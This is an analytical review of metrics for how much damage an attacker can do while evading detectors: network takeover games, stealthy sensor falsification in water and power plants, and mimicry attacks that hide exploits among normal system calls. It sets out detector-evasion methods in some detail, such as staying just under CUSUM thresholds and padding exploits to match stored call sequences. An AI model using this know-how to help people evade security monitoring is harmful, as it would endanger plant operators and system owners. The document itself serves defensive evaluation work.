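A score of 1 would mean that intruders keep nothing. The largest-group detector scored 0.73, failed connections 0.22, graph size 0.14 and address entropy 0.0099. All the detectors together scored 0.80.

The failed-connections detector scores low, even though it is one of the two best on detection rates alone. It depends on the intruder making mistakes, and an intruder who makes many takes over few machines. At 100 addresses per attempt, an intruder with a 10% success rate takes over 10 machines and one with a 90% success rate takes over 90, but the detector is far more likely to catch the intruder who takes over 10. Lowering its threshold from 6 failures to 3 raised its efficiency to 0.50, but the researchers did not recalculate the false alarms this would cause.

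The formula for efficiency compares the intruder's gains with and without the detector over the same number of attempts. But a good detector also makes the intruder stop sooner, and the score doesn't count that benefit.

A detector can score higher on efficiency than another while losing more machines. For the intruder who reaches 20 servers per attempt, the best plan under the rule *k* < 1/*P* is 19 attempts when *P* = 0.05. These put 380 machines at stake, and the intruder can expect to keep 143, for an efficiency of about 0.62. When *P* = 0.5, the rule allows one attempt, which puts 20 machines at stake. The intruder can expect to keep 10, for an efficiency of 0.5.

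The score is also unstable. At these two detection rates, one more attempt would leave the intruder's expected gain unchanged but shift the efficiencies to 0.64 and 0.75, which ranks the detectors correctly again. The score also barely distinguishes between detectors unless they are very good. When *P* is small, whether 5% or 0.5%, an intruder who stops at the best moment keeps about 37% of the machines at stake, so the efficiency is about 0.63.

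This makes the published scores hard to explain. If every attack has some chance of detection and the intruder makes the best number of attempts, the formula can't give a result below 0.5. With the printed limit on *k*, it can't give one below a third, but three of the four individual scores are lower than that.

Attacks that raised no alarm in 100 simulations could be part of the explanation. Their estimated *P* is zero, so the best number of attempts is infinite, and Collins and Reiter don't say how they handled such cases. But these attacks would not easily explain the entropy detector's efficiency of 0.0099. That detector caught 3% to 4.5% of attacks over most of the space, so its efficiency would be roughly 0.03 to 0.05 even if the intruder made only one attempt each time.

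The ranking is still plausible because it matches the detection surfaces and the researchers' explanation of what each detector misses, but the exact values don't show what share of machines each detector would save. Using the same number of attempts for every detector would be a simple fix. With ten attempts, the two detectors in the example would score 0.40 and 0.999. Reporting the 143 and 10 machines directly would be even better, since operators can understand those numbers without knowing the formula.

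### What it would cost to stop the attacker

Collins and Reiter also turned the question around and asked how many false alarms a defender must accept to hold an intruder to one machine. Rearranging the takeover formula gives the detection rate this requires:

$$P=1-\left(\frac{H_{\text{takeover}}}{a\,s\,k}\right)^{1/k}$$

The defender must use the value of *k* that requires the highest *P*. If the intruder reaches at least two servers per attempt, the highest *P* occurs with a single attempt, and the required detection rate is 1 − 1/(*a·s*). If the intruder reaches 20 servers per attempt, the defender must catch 95% of attempts.

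The detectors can manage this only with much lower thresholds. The false-alarm rates marked on the researchers' plots are 3% and 4% for failed connections, 5% and 32% for the largest group, and 32% and 62% for graph size. Operators would not accept these rates for long, because each percentage point adds about ten false alarms per shift. The lowest rate would produce about 29 and the highest nearly 600.

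The marked rates for address entropy are 1.2%, 5% and 13%, lower than those for the largest group, even though entropy had by far the worst efficiency at the original thresholds. The plots mark only a few levels, so they don't prove that entropy is the better detector under this stricter demand. But they suggest that a detector that does badly when allowed almost no false alarms can be competitive when allowed many.

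A defender who can't tolerate false alarms has to allow the intruder more machines. With almost no false alarms, the largest-group detector can hold the intruder to 15 machines over most of the attack space, but an intruder who knows the detector would choose an attack from the rest of the space. The plot of takeover gains against all five detectors combined needs a scale that runs to 250 machines. The residual attacker capability is the highest point on that surface.

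### Where the takeover model is too kind to the defender

The model assumes that detection on one attempt is independent of detection on the others. But the detectors measure the intruder's traffic together with everyone else's, and a quiet network may stay quiet for an hour. Suppose a detection rate of 5% is an average of quiet periods, when the detector never catches the intruder, and busy periods, when it catches 10% of attempts. If each attack of 20 attempts falls entirely within one kind of period, the intruder expects to keep 224 machines instead of 143. An intruder who could recognise the quiet periods would do much better still.

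The defender in the model also cleans up perfectly. If the clean-up missed one captured machine in ten, the attack with 20 attempts would leave the intruder with about 155 machines. Collins and Reiter say that evaluators can add probabilities for imperfect takeovers and imperfect defenders. These probabilities would make the results more realistic, but someone would need to estimate them.

A more serious simplification is that the intruder has only one bot. Collins describes criminal networks that go through several hundred machines a week. Ten bots that attacked at different times, each making a single attempt against a 50% detection rate, would gain an expected 100 machines rather than 10. Bots attacking at the same time would create more unusual traffic and might be easier to detect, but Collins and Reiter leave that case to future work.

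The attack space also leaves out an intruder who spreads from each captured machine to the servers it already communicates with. This attack would stay within the existing groups instead of connecting them, so it could evade the largest-group detector, the best of the five. Collins calls this kind of attack a particularly interesting threat to such detectors.

In one respect the model may be too harsh on the defender. Losing a bot costs the intruder nothing beyond the machines it had captured, so the expected gain is never negative and attacking is always worthwhile. Research on fooling biometric systems, for example with a fake fingerprint, includes the attacker's costs. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) builds the attacker's payoff from four quantities: the reward *r*, the probability of detection *p*, the cost of failure *c<sub>f</sub>* and the cost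 *c* of making the attack. A natural way to combine them is:

$$u=(1-p)\,r-p\,c_f-c$$

The attacker chooses the attack with the highest payoff, and stays away if none is better than doing nothing. In the takeover example with *P* = 0.5, a single attempt gains 10 machines on average. If losing the bot hurt the intruder as much as losing 30 machines, the expected loss of 15 would outweigh that gain, and a rational intruder would leave the network alone. Bots are usually cheap, so this would deter few network intruders. Where failure can lead to arrest, the penalty for failure may matter more than the detection rate.

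### Other goals and other limits

In 2009, Collins extended the method to four strategies. Attacks take place in rounds, and the defender can respond only at the end of each. The attacker wins by reaching a set limit:

| Strategy | Example | What the attacker loses on detection | When the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Taking over machines | Every captured machine | After taking over the whole network |
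| Reconnaissance | Scanning | The chance to continue | After contacting the whole network |
| Saturation | Flooding a server with requests | The machines the defender blocks | While the traffic exceeds what the server can handle |
| Backchannel | Sending a stolen file out of the network | The whole gain | After sending the complete file |

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the length of a round. Collins again allows one false alarm per shift, so with one-minute rounds the rate can be at most about 0.2%. If the detector misses between 10% and 30% of attacks within that limit, the evaluator assumes it misses 30%.

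The backchannel strategy uses the same formula as acquisition, so an attacker who is caught halfway through sending a file gains nothing. That makes sense if half the file is useless, as it might be with an encrypted archive, but not if the file is a list of customers. Suppose a file takes ten rounds to send and the chance of detection is 10% per round. The attacker has a 35% chance of sending all of it, so Collins's formula gives an expected gain of 3.5 parts out of ten. If every part is valuable by itself, the attacker expects to obtain about 6.5.

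Collins's main example is a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker tries to make a server unusable by flooding it with requests. The attacker controls 10,000 machines and the server can handle 500 requests per second. Each round lasts one second. Collins invented a detection curve for the example, in which the probability of detecting a machine that sends *a* requests per second is:

$$D(a)=\frac{\tan^{-1}\left((a-2)/2\right)}{\pi/2}$$

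If the attacker uses all 10,000 machines from the start and the defender blocks those it detects after each round, the flood lasts for a limited time:

| Requests per second from each machine | Chance of detection per round | Requests expected per machine after allowing for detection | Rounds before the flood drops below 500 requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | No limit |
| 3 | 30% | 2.1 | 11 |
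| 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 84% | 1.6 | 2 |

Collins treats 3 requests per second as the best choice because it gives the highest expected payoff for one machine in one round. He also considers an attacker who uses only 167 machines at a time, just enough to exceed the server's capacity, and replaces them as the defender blocks them. The attacker would need to replace about 49 machines each round, so the reserve would last roughly 200 rounds instead of 11.

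But the attacker can do better by sending 2 requests per second from each machine. The invented curve gives no chance of detection at that rate, so 250 machines could keep the server at its limit indefinitely, and a few more would overwhelm it. An evaluator who looked only for the best single round would miss this attack, which is the most damaging one.

The table does not use the formula that Collins prints for the number of machines left after *k* rounds. With *N* machines at the start and a probability of detection *D*, he gives:

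$$N\left(1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}D^i\right)$$

This formula can't be right, because it can give a negative number of machines. With *D* = 0.7 and two rounds, the bracket is 1 − 0.7 − 0.49 = −0.19, so an attacker who started with 10,000 machines would have −1,900 left. The formula also fails when *D* is below 0.5, because the attacker then never runs out of machines. With *D* = 0.3, more than 5,700 of the 10,000 would survive forever.

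If the defender blocks a share *D* of the remaining machines each round, the number left after *k* rounds is *N*(1 − *D*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This gives 900 machines after two rounds in the first case. It also gives the 11 rounds in the table. That figure fits the scale of Collins's plot, so he may have used the correct formula in his calculations.

The printed formula for reconnaissance contains an extra factor of *k*. For 20 rounds of 20 addresses each and a 5% chance of detection, it gives more than 5,000 scanned addresses, although the attacker contacts only 400. The 2008 formula for scanning doesn't have this problem.

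Collins warns that his results can show whether one defence is notably better than another, but that the numbers have no realistic connection yet with events on actual networks. The errors in the formulas are another reason for caution. Even to rank defences, an evaluator needs to let the attacker respond to each one. Collins suggests preferring the defence that gives the attacker the lower payoff at the same attack point, but an attacker facing that defence may move to a different point. In the denial-of-service example, a defence that caught every machine sending 3 requests per second but none sending 2 would look excellent at 3, and the attacker could still flood the target at 2.

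Some defences don't raise alarms, so a detection rate is meaningless for them. *A Cost-Based Mechanism for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Collins, later proposed a way to measure the strength of defences that keep changing which network address leads to which machine. For these defences, an evaluator can ask how much an attacker's old list of servers is worth after the addresses change.

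## How much physical damage can an attacker do without raising an alarm?

Collins and Reiter's intruder always runs some risk of detection. An attacker who can falsify a sensor in an industrial plant may be able to avoid that risk completely by keeping each false reading close to the detector's prediction while letting the errors add up. Urbina and colleagues tried this on a small water-treatment plant. When the detector checked each reading separately, an undetected attacker could make a tank overflow. A detector that kept a running total of small discrepancies could prevent the overflow, but with about one false alarm every three hours.

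### Checking readings against physics

In an automated plant, sensors report quantities such as the level of a tank to a controller, which adjusts the level by sending commands to pumps and valves. An attacker who makes a full tank look half empty can get the controller to keep filling it.

To catch this, a detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant. For a tank with base area *A* and one reading per second, the prediction is:

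$$\hat h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}}}{A}$$

Here *h<sub>k</sub>* is the last reported level, and the two *Q* terms are the volumes of water that flow in and out during the second. The residual, *r*, is the difference between the next reading and its predicted value. It is rarely zero even without an attack, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the detector needs a rule for deciding when a residual is too large.

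When a process is too complicated to describe from first principles, engineers fit a model to recorded data instead. An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next reading from its previous ones. A linear state-space model also uses the commands sent to pumps and valves, so it predicts a rising level after a valve opens.

### Single readings and running totals

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the size of one residual, |*r*|, exceeds a threshold τ. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) also remembers earlier residuals. It keeps a total *S*, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

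$$S_{k+1}=\max(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-\delta)$$

The alarm goes off when the total *S* exceeds the threshold τ, and *S* then resets to zero. The drift allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so *S* usually stays low unless discrepancies persist.

An attacker who knows these settings can calculate the largest false reading that is still safe to send. Against the single-reading test, every reading can differ from its prediction by τ, so the deviations add up to *N*τ after *N* readings. Against the cumulative test, the attacker can use up the whole threshold at once with a deviation of τ + δ, but after that only δ per reading is available. The total is then τ + *N*δ. Over 100 readings, two made-up detectors would allow:

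| Test | Settings | First deviation | Each later deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | Threshold 3 | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| Cumulative sum | Threshold 10, allowance 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 60 |

In the tank, each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the gap between the real and reported levels keeps growing. If the units are millimetres, the gap after 100 seconds is 30 cm with the first test and 6 cm with the second. Doubling both thresholds would raise these gaps to 60 cm and 7 cm. The second gap grows less because the attacker can use up the cumulative threshold only once, so over a long attack the allowance matters far more than the threshold.

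This comparison is fair only if both tests raise false alarms equally often. Suppose the normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The single-reading test then raises a false alarm about once every 370 readings. The average size of a residual is about 0.8, which exceeds the cumulative test's allowance of 0.5. The cumulative total therefore climbs by about 0.3 per reading and passes 10 after roughly 34 readings, even with no attacker present. The cumulative test limits the attacker to 60 partly because it raises about ten times as many false alarms.

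The single-reading test could also limit the attacker's total to 60 with a threshold of 0.6, but more than half of all normal readings would then set it off. A fairer comparison changes the cumulative test instead. By an approximate calculation, an allowance of 1 and a threshold of about 4 would give about one false alarm every 370 readings, and the attacker's total would be about 104. This reduces the cumulative test's advantage from fivefold to about threefold.

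### Plotting damage against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues plot the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause against the expected time between false alarms. The evaluator estimates that time for each threshold by running the plant without attacks and dividing the running time by the number of false alarms. Each detector produces a curve, and the detector with the lower curve is better at a given expected time between false alarms.

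They prefer the time between false alarms to the false-alarm rate because a cumulative test may need several readings to reach a decision. A rate of 0.1% per decision means little to an operator who doesn't know how many decisions the detector makes in a day. The vertical axis can also show a measure suited to the plant, such as how much an attack spoils the product.

The attacks are greedy, meaning each false reading has the largest deviation available at that moment. An attacker who planned ahead might do more damage in some plants, so the measured curve may be too low.

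The paper's review of earlier research shows why a common measure was needed. Of the 45 entries in its comparison, 33 used a single-reading test, although five of these were ambiguous, and 14 used a test with some memory, including two that used both kinds. Twenty-one entries included the impact of attacks and nine included the false-positive rate. Drawing the curve requires both quantities, but only one entry, on data from electricity meters, had both.

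The curve is also based on the assumption that a false alarm only takes up an operator's attention. If the plant responds automatically, the response itself could be dangerous. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which an alarm made the controller ignore its sensors and rely on predictions. The main concern there was that a false alarm could push the plant into an unsafe state, and the researchers designed the response to prevent this.

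### Testing the measure on water and electricity

No single kind of experiment measures both false alarms and undetected damage well. Data from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but operators won't let researchers attack the plant. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are only as realistic as the simulated noise. Urbina and colleagues used data from a working plant, simulations, and a room-sized water-treatment plant built for experiments.

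One stage of the small plant controls the water's acidity. A pump adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. In the first trial, a simple linear model with a cumulative test caught every attack, including one on the pump that the single-reading test missed. An ROC curve for these attacks would have shown perfect detection.

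The result changed when the attacker adapted. Even against a more detailed linear model, an undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model increased that time to more than five minutes, but no model could delay the attacker indefinitely. The extra time is useful only if somebody independently checks the water before the pH falls that far.

In the tank experiment, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one. If the gap exceeds 0.3 metres by the time the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, water spills. The researchers used 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-reading test prevented a spill only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented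 a spill at a setting with 170 minutes between false alarms. That figure is rough, because the attack-free recording lasted only eight hours and would have contained about three false alarms.

The researchers also recorded network traffic from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers, and worked out what ten-minute attacks on the recorded signals could achieve. The cumulative test again did better. The researchers improved the autoregressive model by letting it use pairs of sensors that normally move together. An attacker who falsifies one sensor then has to keep its readings consistent with the other's. This helps only if the attacker can't falsify both.

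The last experiment simulated a power grid that should run at 60 hertz (cycles per second). The attacker controlled the equipment that adjusts the frequency, but not the sensors. The state-space model kept the deviation about ten times smaller than the autoregressive model did. The cumulative test did better than the single-reading test except at extremely low thresholds, where false alarms came about every 2.4 seconds. The simulated attacker knew how much electricity customers were about to use, so real attackers would probably do less damage.

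The choice of controller also affected how much damage the attacker could do, even with the same kind of detector. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz indefinitely. Adding an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back but let the attacker cause a larger deviation for a short time. A sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators, so the integral controller scores better on the final deviation but can score worse on the largest one. The integral term made no difference to the lasting error from false sensor readings.

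### Every state an attacker can reach

A plant usually has several important quantities, such as the levels of different tanks, and an attack may change all of them. Control engineers describe the plant's condition at any moment by a list of numbers called its state. The reachable set contains every state that an attacker can drive the plant into without being detected.

The reachable set is easy to calculate when there is only one quantity. Suppose 90% of any deviation remains after each step, and the attacker can push the quantity by up to 1 unit per step, in either direction, without raising an alarm. If every push is 1 unit in the same direction, the deviation grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71, but never passes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The reachable set runs from −10 to 10. With two quantities, the set is an area, and with three it is a solid.

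Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018), in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, propose the volume of this set as a security score. The exact shape is usually too hard to compute, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere, in three steps:

1. They assume that ordinary disturbances have a known maximum size, and calculate an ellipsoid containing every residual that these disturbances can cause. The detector raises an alarm only when a residual falls outside it.
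2. They let the attacker choose any residual inside that ellipsoid, using false readings from the sensors under attack.
3. They follow the effects of every such choice, together with every possible disturbance, through a linear model of the plant and its controller. A computer then searches for a small ellipsoid that contains all the resulting states.

If *x* is the state, the final ellipsoid has the form:

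$$\mathcal{E}=\{x:\;x^{\mathsf T}P\,x\le\rho\}$$

The matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape, and the number ρ scales it. For a given ρ, its volume is proportional to 1/√(det *P*), where det is the determinant. Finding *P* is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it reliably. The same approach can help design a defence by looking for controller and detector settings that shrink the ellipsoid while the plant still performs well in normal operation.

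This ellipsoid is an upper bound on what the attacker can do, whereas the greedy attacks on the water plant give a lower bound. This approach also avoids the trade-off with false alarms, because the detector tolerates every residual that a permitted disturbance can cause and so never raises a false alarm once the plant has settled. But if a few real disturbances are much larger than the rest, an engineer has to make the alarm region large enough to include them, and the attacker can use all of that room.

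### A large volume may be harmless

A set of reachable states can be small and still include a disaster. Suppose one detector lets an attacker move the pressure in a vessel by up to 10 units and its temperature by up to 0.1, while another limits both changes to 2. If both sets are ellipses, the first has a quarter of the second's area. But if the vessel bursts at 5 units above normal pressure, an attacker can burst it only under the first detector.

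Murguia and colleagues therefore propose a second score, which is the shortest distance from the ellipsoid to the critical states, such as a pressure above the vessel's rating. If the critical states lie beyond a flat boundary at distance *b* from the normal state, and *c* is a vector of length 1 pointing straight at that boundary, the distance is:

$$d=b-\sqrt{\rho\,c^{\mathsf T}P^{-1}c}$$

The square root measures how far the ellipsoid extends towards danger. The preprint's version of this formula divides by the scaling number instead of multiplying by it. That must be a mistake, because enlarging the ellipsoid would then move it further from danger.

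Their example is a simulated system with three sensors, where danger begins when the first state variable falls to −15. These are the published scores, with the distance also converted into how far the ellipsoid extends towards −15:

| Sensors the attacker falsifies | Volume | Distance to danger | Furthest reach towards danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 8.07 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 454 | 4.20 | 10.80 |
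| 3 | 219 | 8.60 | 6.40 |
| 1 and 2 | 953 | −2.38 | 17.38 |
| 1 and 3 | 280 | 6.85 | 8.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 2,063 | −6.67 | 21.67 |
| All three | 4,300 | −23.01 | 38.01 |

The two scores rank sensors 1 and 3 differently. Falsifying sensor 3 lets the attacker reach a larger set of states than falsifying sensor 1, but those states stay further from danger. If the operator can afford to secure two of the three sensors, Murguia and colleagues recommend 2 and 3, which leaves the attacker with the smallest volume of reachable states. Securing sensors 1 and 2 would leave a larger volume but keep the plant slightly further from danger, which seems the better choice if −15 is the only limit that matters. If the operator can secure only one sensor, sensor 2 is the best choice on both scores.

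A positive distance proves that an undetected attacker can't reach the critical states, if the model is right. A negative distance is inconclusive, because the ellipsoid is larger than the true reachable set and may include critical states that the true set doesn't. The paper explains this clearly, but then describes the negative distances in its example as evidence that attackers can reach critical states undetected, when they show only that the calculation can't rule this out.

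Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) propose an extra alarm in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*. They calculate the states that an attacker can reach while the detector stays silent and the plant remains safe, then use these to work out which commands the controller could be sending. Any other command means that an attack is pushing the plant towards a critical state, even though the sensor readings look normal. The monitor needs to watch only the control commands, which gives an attacker fewer signals to tamper with. Their plant model contains no random disturbances, so a real monitor would need some margin for noise.

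Distance to danger is also an incomplete measure because it can miss slow damage. Escudero and colleagues point out that undetected attacks often do this kind of damage, such as making equipment age faster. A pump that an attacker switches on and off too often may wear out without the plant ever entering a critical state. To measure this damage, an evaluator would have to add up wear over time, much as Urbina and colleagues suggest with their adjustable vertical axis.

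### Silence can give an attacker away

The attackers described so far never trigger an alarm, which could itself look suspicious in a plant with regular false alarms. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, call these zero-alarm attacks and point out that the false alarms stop as soon as the attack starts. They define a hidden attack as one that leaves the alarm rate unchanged.

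Silence from the alarm looks more suspicious the longer it lasts. If false alarms arrive at random once an hour on average, the chance of an eight-hour shift without one is about one in 3,000. In the tank experiment, false alarms were 170 minutes apart on average, so a quiet 40 minutes would happen about 79% of the time and nobody would notice it.

Hidden attacks can be far more powerful than zero-alarm attacks. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares the two against a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector combines the residuals from two sensors into a single number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds about 6. A zero-alarm attacker must always keep the number at or below this threshold, but a hidden attacker can keep it at the threshold for 95% of the time and send readings of any size for the other 5%.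 Because those readings are unlimited, so is the reachable set.

In the researchers' simulations, the set of states grew noticeably only when the occasional large values reached ten times the threshold. They also calculated an ellipsoid for hidden attacks, but had to leave out the readings above the threshold to get a finite answer. This gave the same ellipsoid as for zero-alarm attacks, so comparing the two can't show how much more a hidden attacker could do.

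The threat depends on operators ignoring how far a reading exceeds the alarm threshold. With the bell-curve noise in the study, a reading would exceed ten times the threshold about once in ten trillion readings, so an operator who saw one would know something was wrong. Even twice the threshold should occur only about once in 400 readings, so an attacker who reached it 5% of the time would stand out fairly soon. A second alarm with a much higher threshold would remove most of the attacker's advantage, and Hashemi and colleagues suggest combining detectors.

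Other researchers define both stealth and impact differently. Murguia and colleagues describe work in which an attacker counts as stealthy if the plant's estimated states look statistically similar to normal ones, and the score is how much less accurate those estimates become. Another measure is the smallest number of sensors and actuators an attacker must control to stay undetected. It reflects how hard the attack would be, but not how much harm it would do. A third is the estimated probability that critical quantities leave a safe region, which would suit a defender who cares mainly about avoiding a disaster.

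### When nobody knows the noise

All these scores depend on assumptions about ordinary disturbances. Murguia, Shames and colleagues assume a known maximum, while Hashemi and colleagues assume a bell curve. Real noise often has heavier tails, so very large values are more common. About 0.27% of values in a bell curve lie more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with about 1.4% in a Laplace distribution, a common heavy-tailed model. An engineer who assumed a bell curve and set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations would then get about five times as many false alarms as planned, and might raise the threshold, which would let larger attacks go undetected.

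Feng, Lan and Shang (2025), in *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, drop the assumption that the distribution of disturbances is known. They consider every distribution that is close enough to the recorded disturbances in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. They search for the detector that gives the attacker the smallest ellipsoid while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit for all these distributions.

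They tested the method on a simulated system of three connected tanks with Laplace noise, using 200 recorded samples to design the detector and 200,000 further readings to test it. A standard detector designed for bell-curve noise produced what they call an "alarm flood". Their detector kept false alarms below the chosen limit, which they varied from 3% to 20%. These limits are high for a detector that takes a reading every five seconds, since even 3% would mean a false alarm roughly every three minutes.

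A detector that must tolerate more kinds of disturbance generally has to tolerate more kinds of attack, and Feng and colleagues describe their method as a trade-off between the two. Their ellipsoid covers only the disturbances in a chosen confidence region, which in the false-alarm comparison was guaranteed to contain just 80% of them. More importantly, the calculation excludes the part of any attack that has no effect on the residual, because no threshold could catch it. That makes sense when designing a detector, but it means that a plant with a low score may still be vulnerable to such attacks.

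### When the model is wrong

Even if the noise is known, an error in the model of the plant can make the estimate of harm too low. In the earlier example with one quantity, 90% of each deviation remained after a step, and the attacker could reach 10. If the true figure is 95%, the attacker can reach 20, and nothing in the original calculation would show the error. If it is 100% or more, the deviation can grow without limit. Murguia and Ruths likewise find that if a plant is unstable without its controller, an attacker who falsifies all the sensors can make the errors grow without limit. Their method, like that of Hashemi and colleagues, therefore covers only plants that would settle down by themselves.

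A poor model distorts the score less when researchers test the attacks on a real plant. In the acidity experiment, the linear model described the process poorly, and the measured curve showed that this let the attacker do more damage. An ellipsoid calculated from the same model would have described the model's reachable states rather than the real plant's, and might have been misleadingly small. For equipment that behaves very differently from a linear model, a few real attacks on a testbed are probably more trustworthy than a precise bound.

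Some attacks defeat even a perfect model. Urbina and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator. The attacker can drive the plant anywhere while reporting the readings that the model predicts, so the residual contains only ordinary noise. Some plants also have movements that don't show up in the sensors, and an attacker can exploit these with much less control. Lowering the threshold won't help in either case. The operator needs another measurement that the attacker can't change, which can be as simple as having a person look into the tank.

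## What can an attacker do while imitating a normal program?

Like an attacker who falsifies a sensor, an attacker who has taken over a program can avoid an alarm by making the program do only what it might have done anyway. Researchers have scored what monitors still let such an attacker do in two ways. Some count the dangerous actions that a monitor permits. Others test whether the permitted actions are enough to reach a particular goal, which is much closer to measuring residual attacker capability. The two methods can give very different results. One defence removed about 99% of an attacker's options but still let the attacker run any code.

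### Watching what a program asks for

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program, and each request it makes is a system call. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the program can make it run new instructions, but these also need system calls to do much damage elsewhere on the machine.

Stephanie Forrest and colleagues designed an influential monitor based on this fact, which *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes. The monitor records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use, and later counts the runs it has not recorded before. If a mail program suddenly edits a file, starts listening for network connections and launches another process, several unfamiliar runs will appear.

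Wagner and Soto tested a descendant of this monitor, called pH, which also slows the program down. If *m* of the recent runs are unfamiliar, pH delays the next call by 2<sup>*m*</sup> time units. Ten unfamiliar runs cause a delay of 1,024 units, which can stall an attack before anyone responds to the alarm.

### Hiding an attack among normal calls

A mimicry attack reaches its goal through a sequence of calls that the monitor accepts as normal. Let *A* be the set of all sequences that the monitor accepts, and *M* the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists if the two sets overlap:

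$$A\cap M\neq\varnothing$$

The overlap is often easy to find because *M* is so large. An attacker can pad an attack with calls that have no effect until the whole sequence looks normal. Most monitors at the time also ignored a call's arguments, which specify things like the file to open or the program to run. Opening the password file therefore looked the same to them as opening any other file.

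Wagner and Soto assume the attacker knows how the monitor works and can take over the program without making a system call. They also assume the attacker can guess most of the monitor's stored runs, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines.

The researchers trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server, then took a published attack that gives the intruder a command shell. A computer search found no version of the attack that pH would accept, because three of its system calls always produced sequences pH had not seen in training. They then changed the goal to adding an administrator account to the password file. This time the search found an acceptable sequence of more than 130 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack.

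The sequence contained no unfamiliar runs, so no alarm threshold would have caught it. The monitor did prevent the attacker from getting an immediate shell, but an attacker who has gained an administrator account has lost little. Wagner and Soto used a separate program to confirm that the sequence matched the stored runs, but they did not carry out the disguised attack.

Some attacks work without any suspicious system calls to disguise. Wagner and Soto imagine a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive, while its system calls could look completely normal. They think an attacker can do only limited harm to the rest of the system without making any system calls, but the altered emails could still harm the company.

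### Counting the dangerous calls that remain

Wagner and Dean proposed a score for these monitors in 2001, called the average branching factor. The evaluator first decides which system calls are potentially dangerous, then runs the program normally. After each call, the evaluator counts the dangerous calls that the monitor would accept next. If the program makes *N* calls and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the count after call *i*, the score is:

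$$\text{average branching factor}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i$$

A lower score means that the attacker has fewer chances to make a dangerous call.

*Automated Discovery of Mimicry Attacks* (Giffin, Jha and Miller, 2006) gives the example of a toy program that has administrator privileges in reserve and accepts two commands. For "run", it gives up those privileges, writes a log entry and runs a file. For "echo", it writes a log entry, looks up a file's size, opens the file, maps it into memory and writes out its contents.

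Three of the models they compare differ in how much they remember:

- The pairs model remembers only the last call, and accepts any call that can ever follow it.
- The flow-chart model follows the program's structure. But both commands use the same logging function, and when that function finishes, the model forgets which command it was serving.
- The flow chart with memory also tracks where each function must return to, so it can't confuse the two commands.

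Suppose the dangerous calls are those that change the user's identity, open a file or run a program. For a normal "echo" command, the counts are:

| Call just made | Pairs | Flow chart | Flow chart with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the command | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write a log entry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Look up the file's size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map the file into memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
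| Write out the contents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.50** | **0.33** |

The flow chart with memory does best because it doesn't allow an "echo" command to run a program after the log entry. The improvement can be much larger in real software. *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* reports that tracking return points cut the average branching factor of procmail, a mail-handling program, from 14.2 to 0.8.

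However, the score depends on what the program is doing. For a normal "run" command, all three models in the example score 0.50. Giffin and colleagues point out that a complete evaluation would have to cover every path through the program, which is extremely hard. They also object that the score covers only the next call. An attacker can make several safe calls to reach a part of the model where an attack is possible, and most attacks need more than one call.

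### Testing whether the attacker can reach a goal

Giffin and colleagues instead searched each model for an accepted sequence that would leave the operating system in an unsafe state. They included a fourth model, which like Forrest's monitor stores short runs of calls. These are the results for the toy program:

| Attacker's goal | Pairs | Flow chart | Flow chart with memory | Stored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
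| Run a shell with administrator privileges | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Write to the password file | Possible | Possible | Always detected | Always detected |
| Write to the password file, then run an ordinary shell | Possible | Always detected | Always detected | Always detected |

Reducing the average branching factor from 0.67 to 0.33 prevents the attacker from changing the password file, but not from causing the worst outcome. The "run" command already changes the user's identity and then runs a program. An attacker only has to make the same calls with different arguments, so that the program takes up its reserve privileges instead of giving them up.

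The average branching factor is a score for *A*, the set of sequences that the monitor permits. The search looks for sequences in *A* that are also in *M*, the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Even a small *A* can still contain such sequences.

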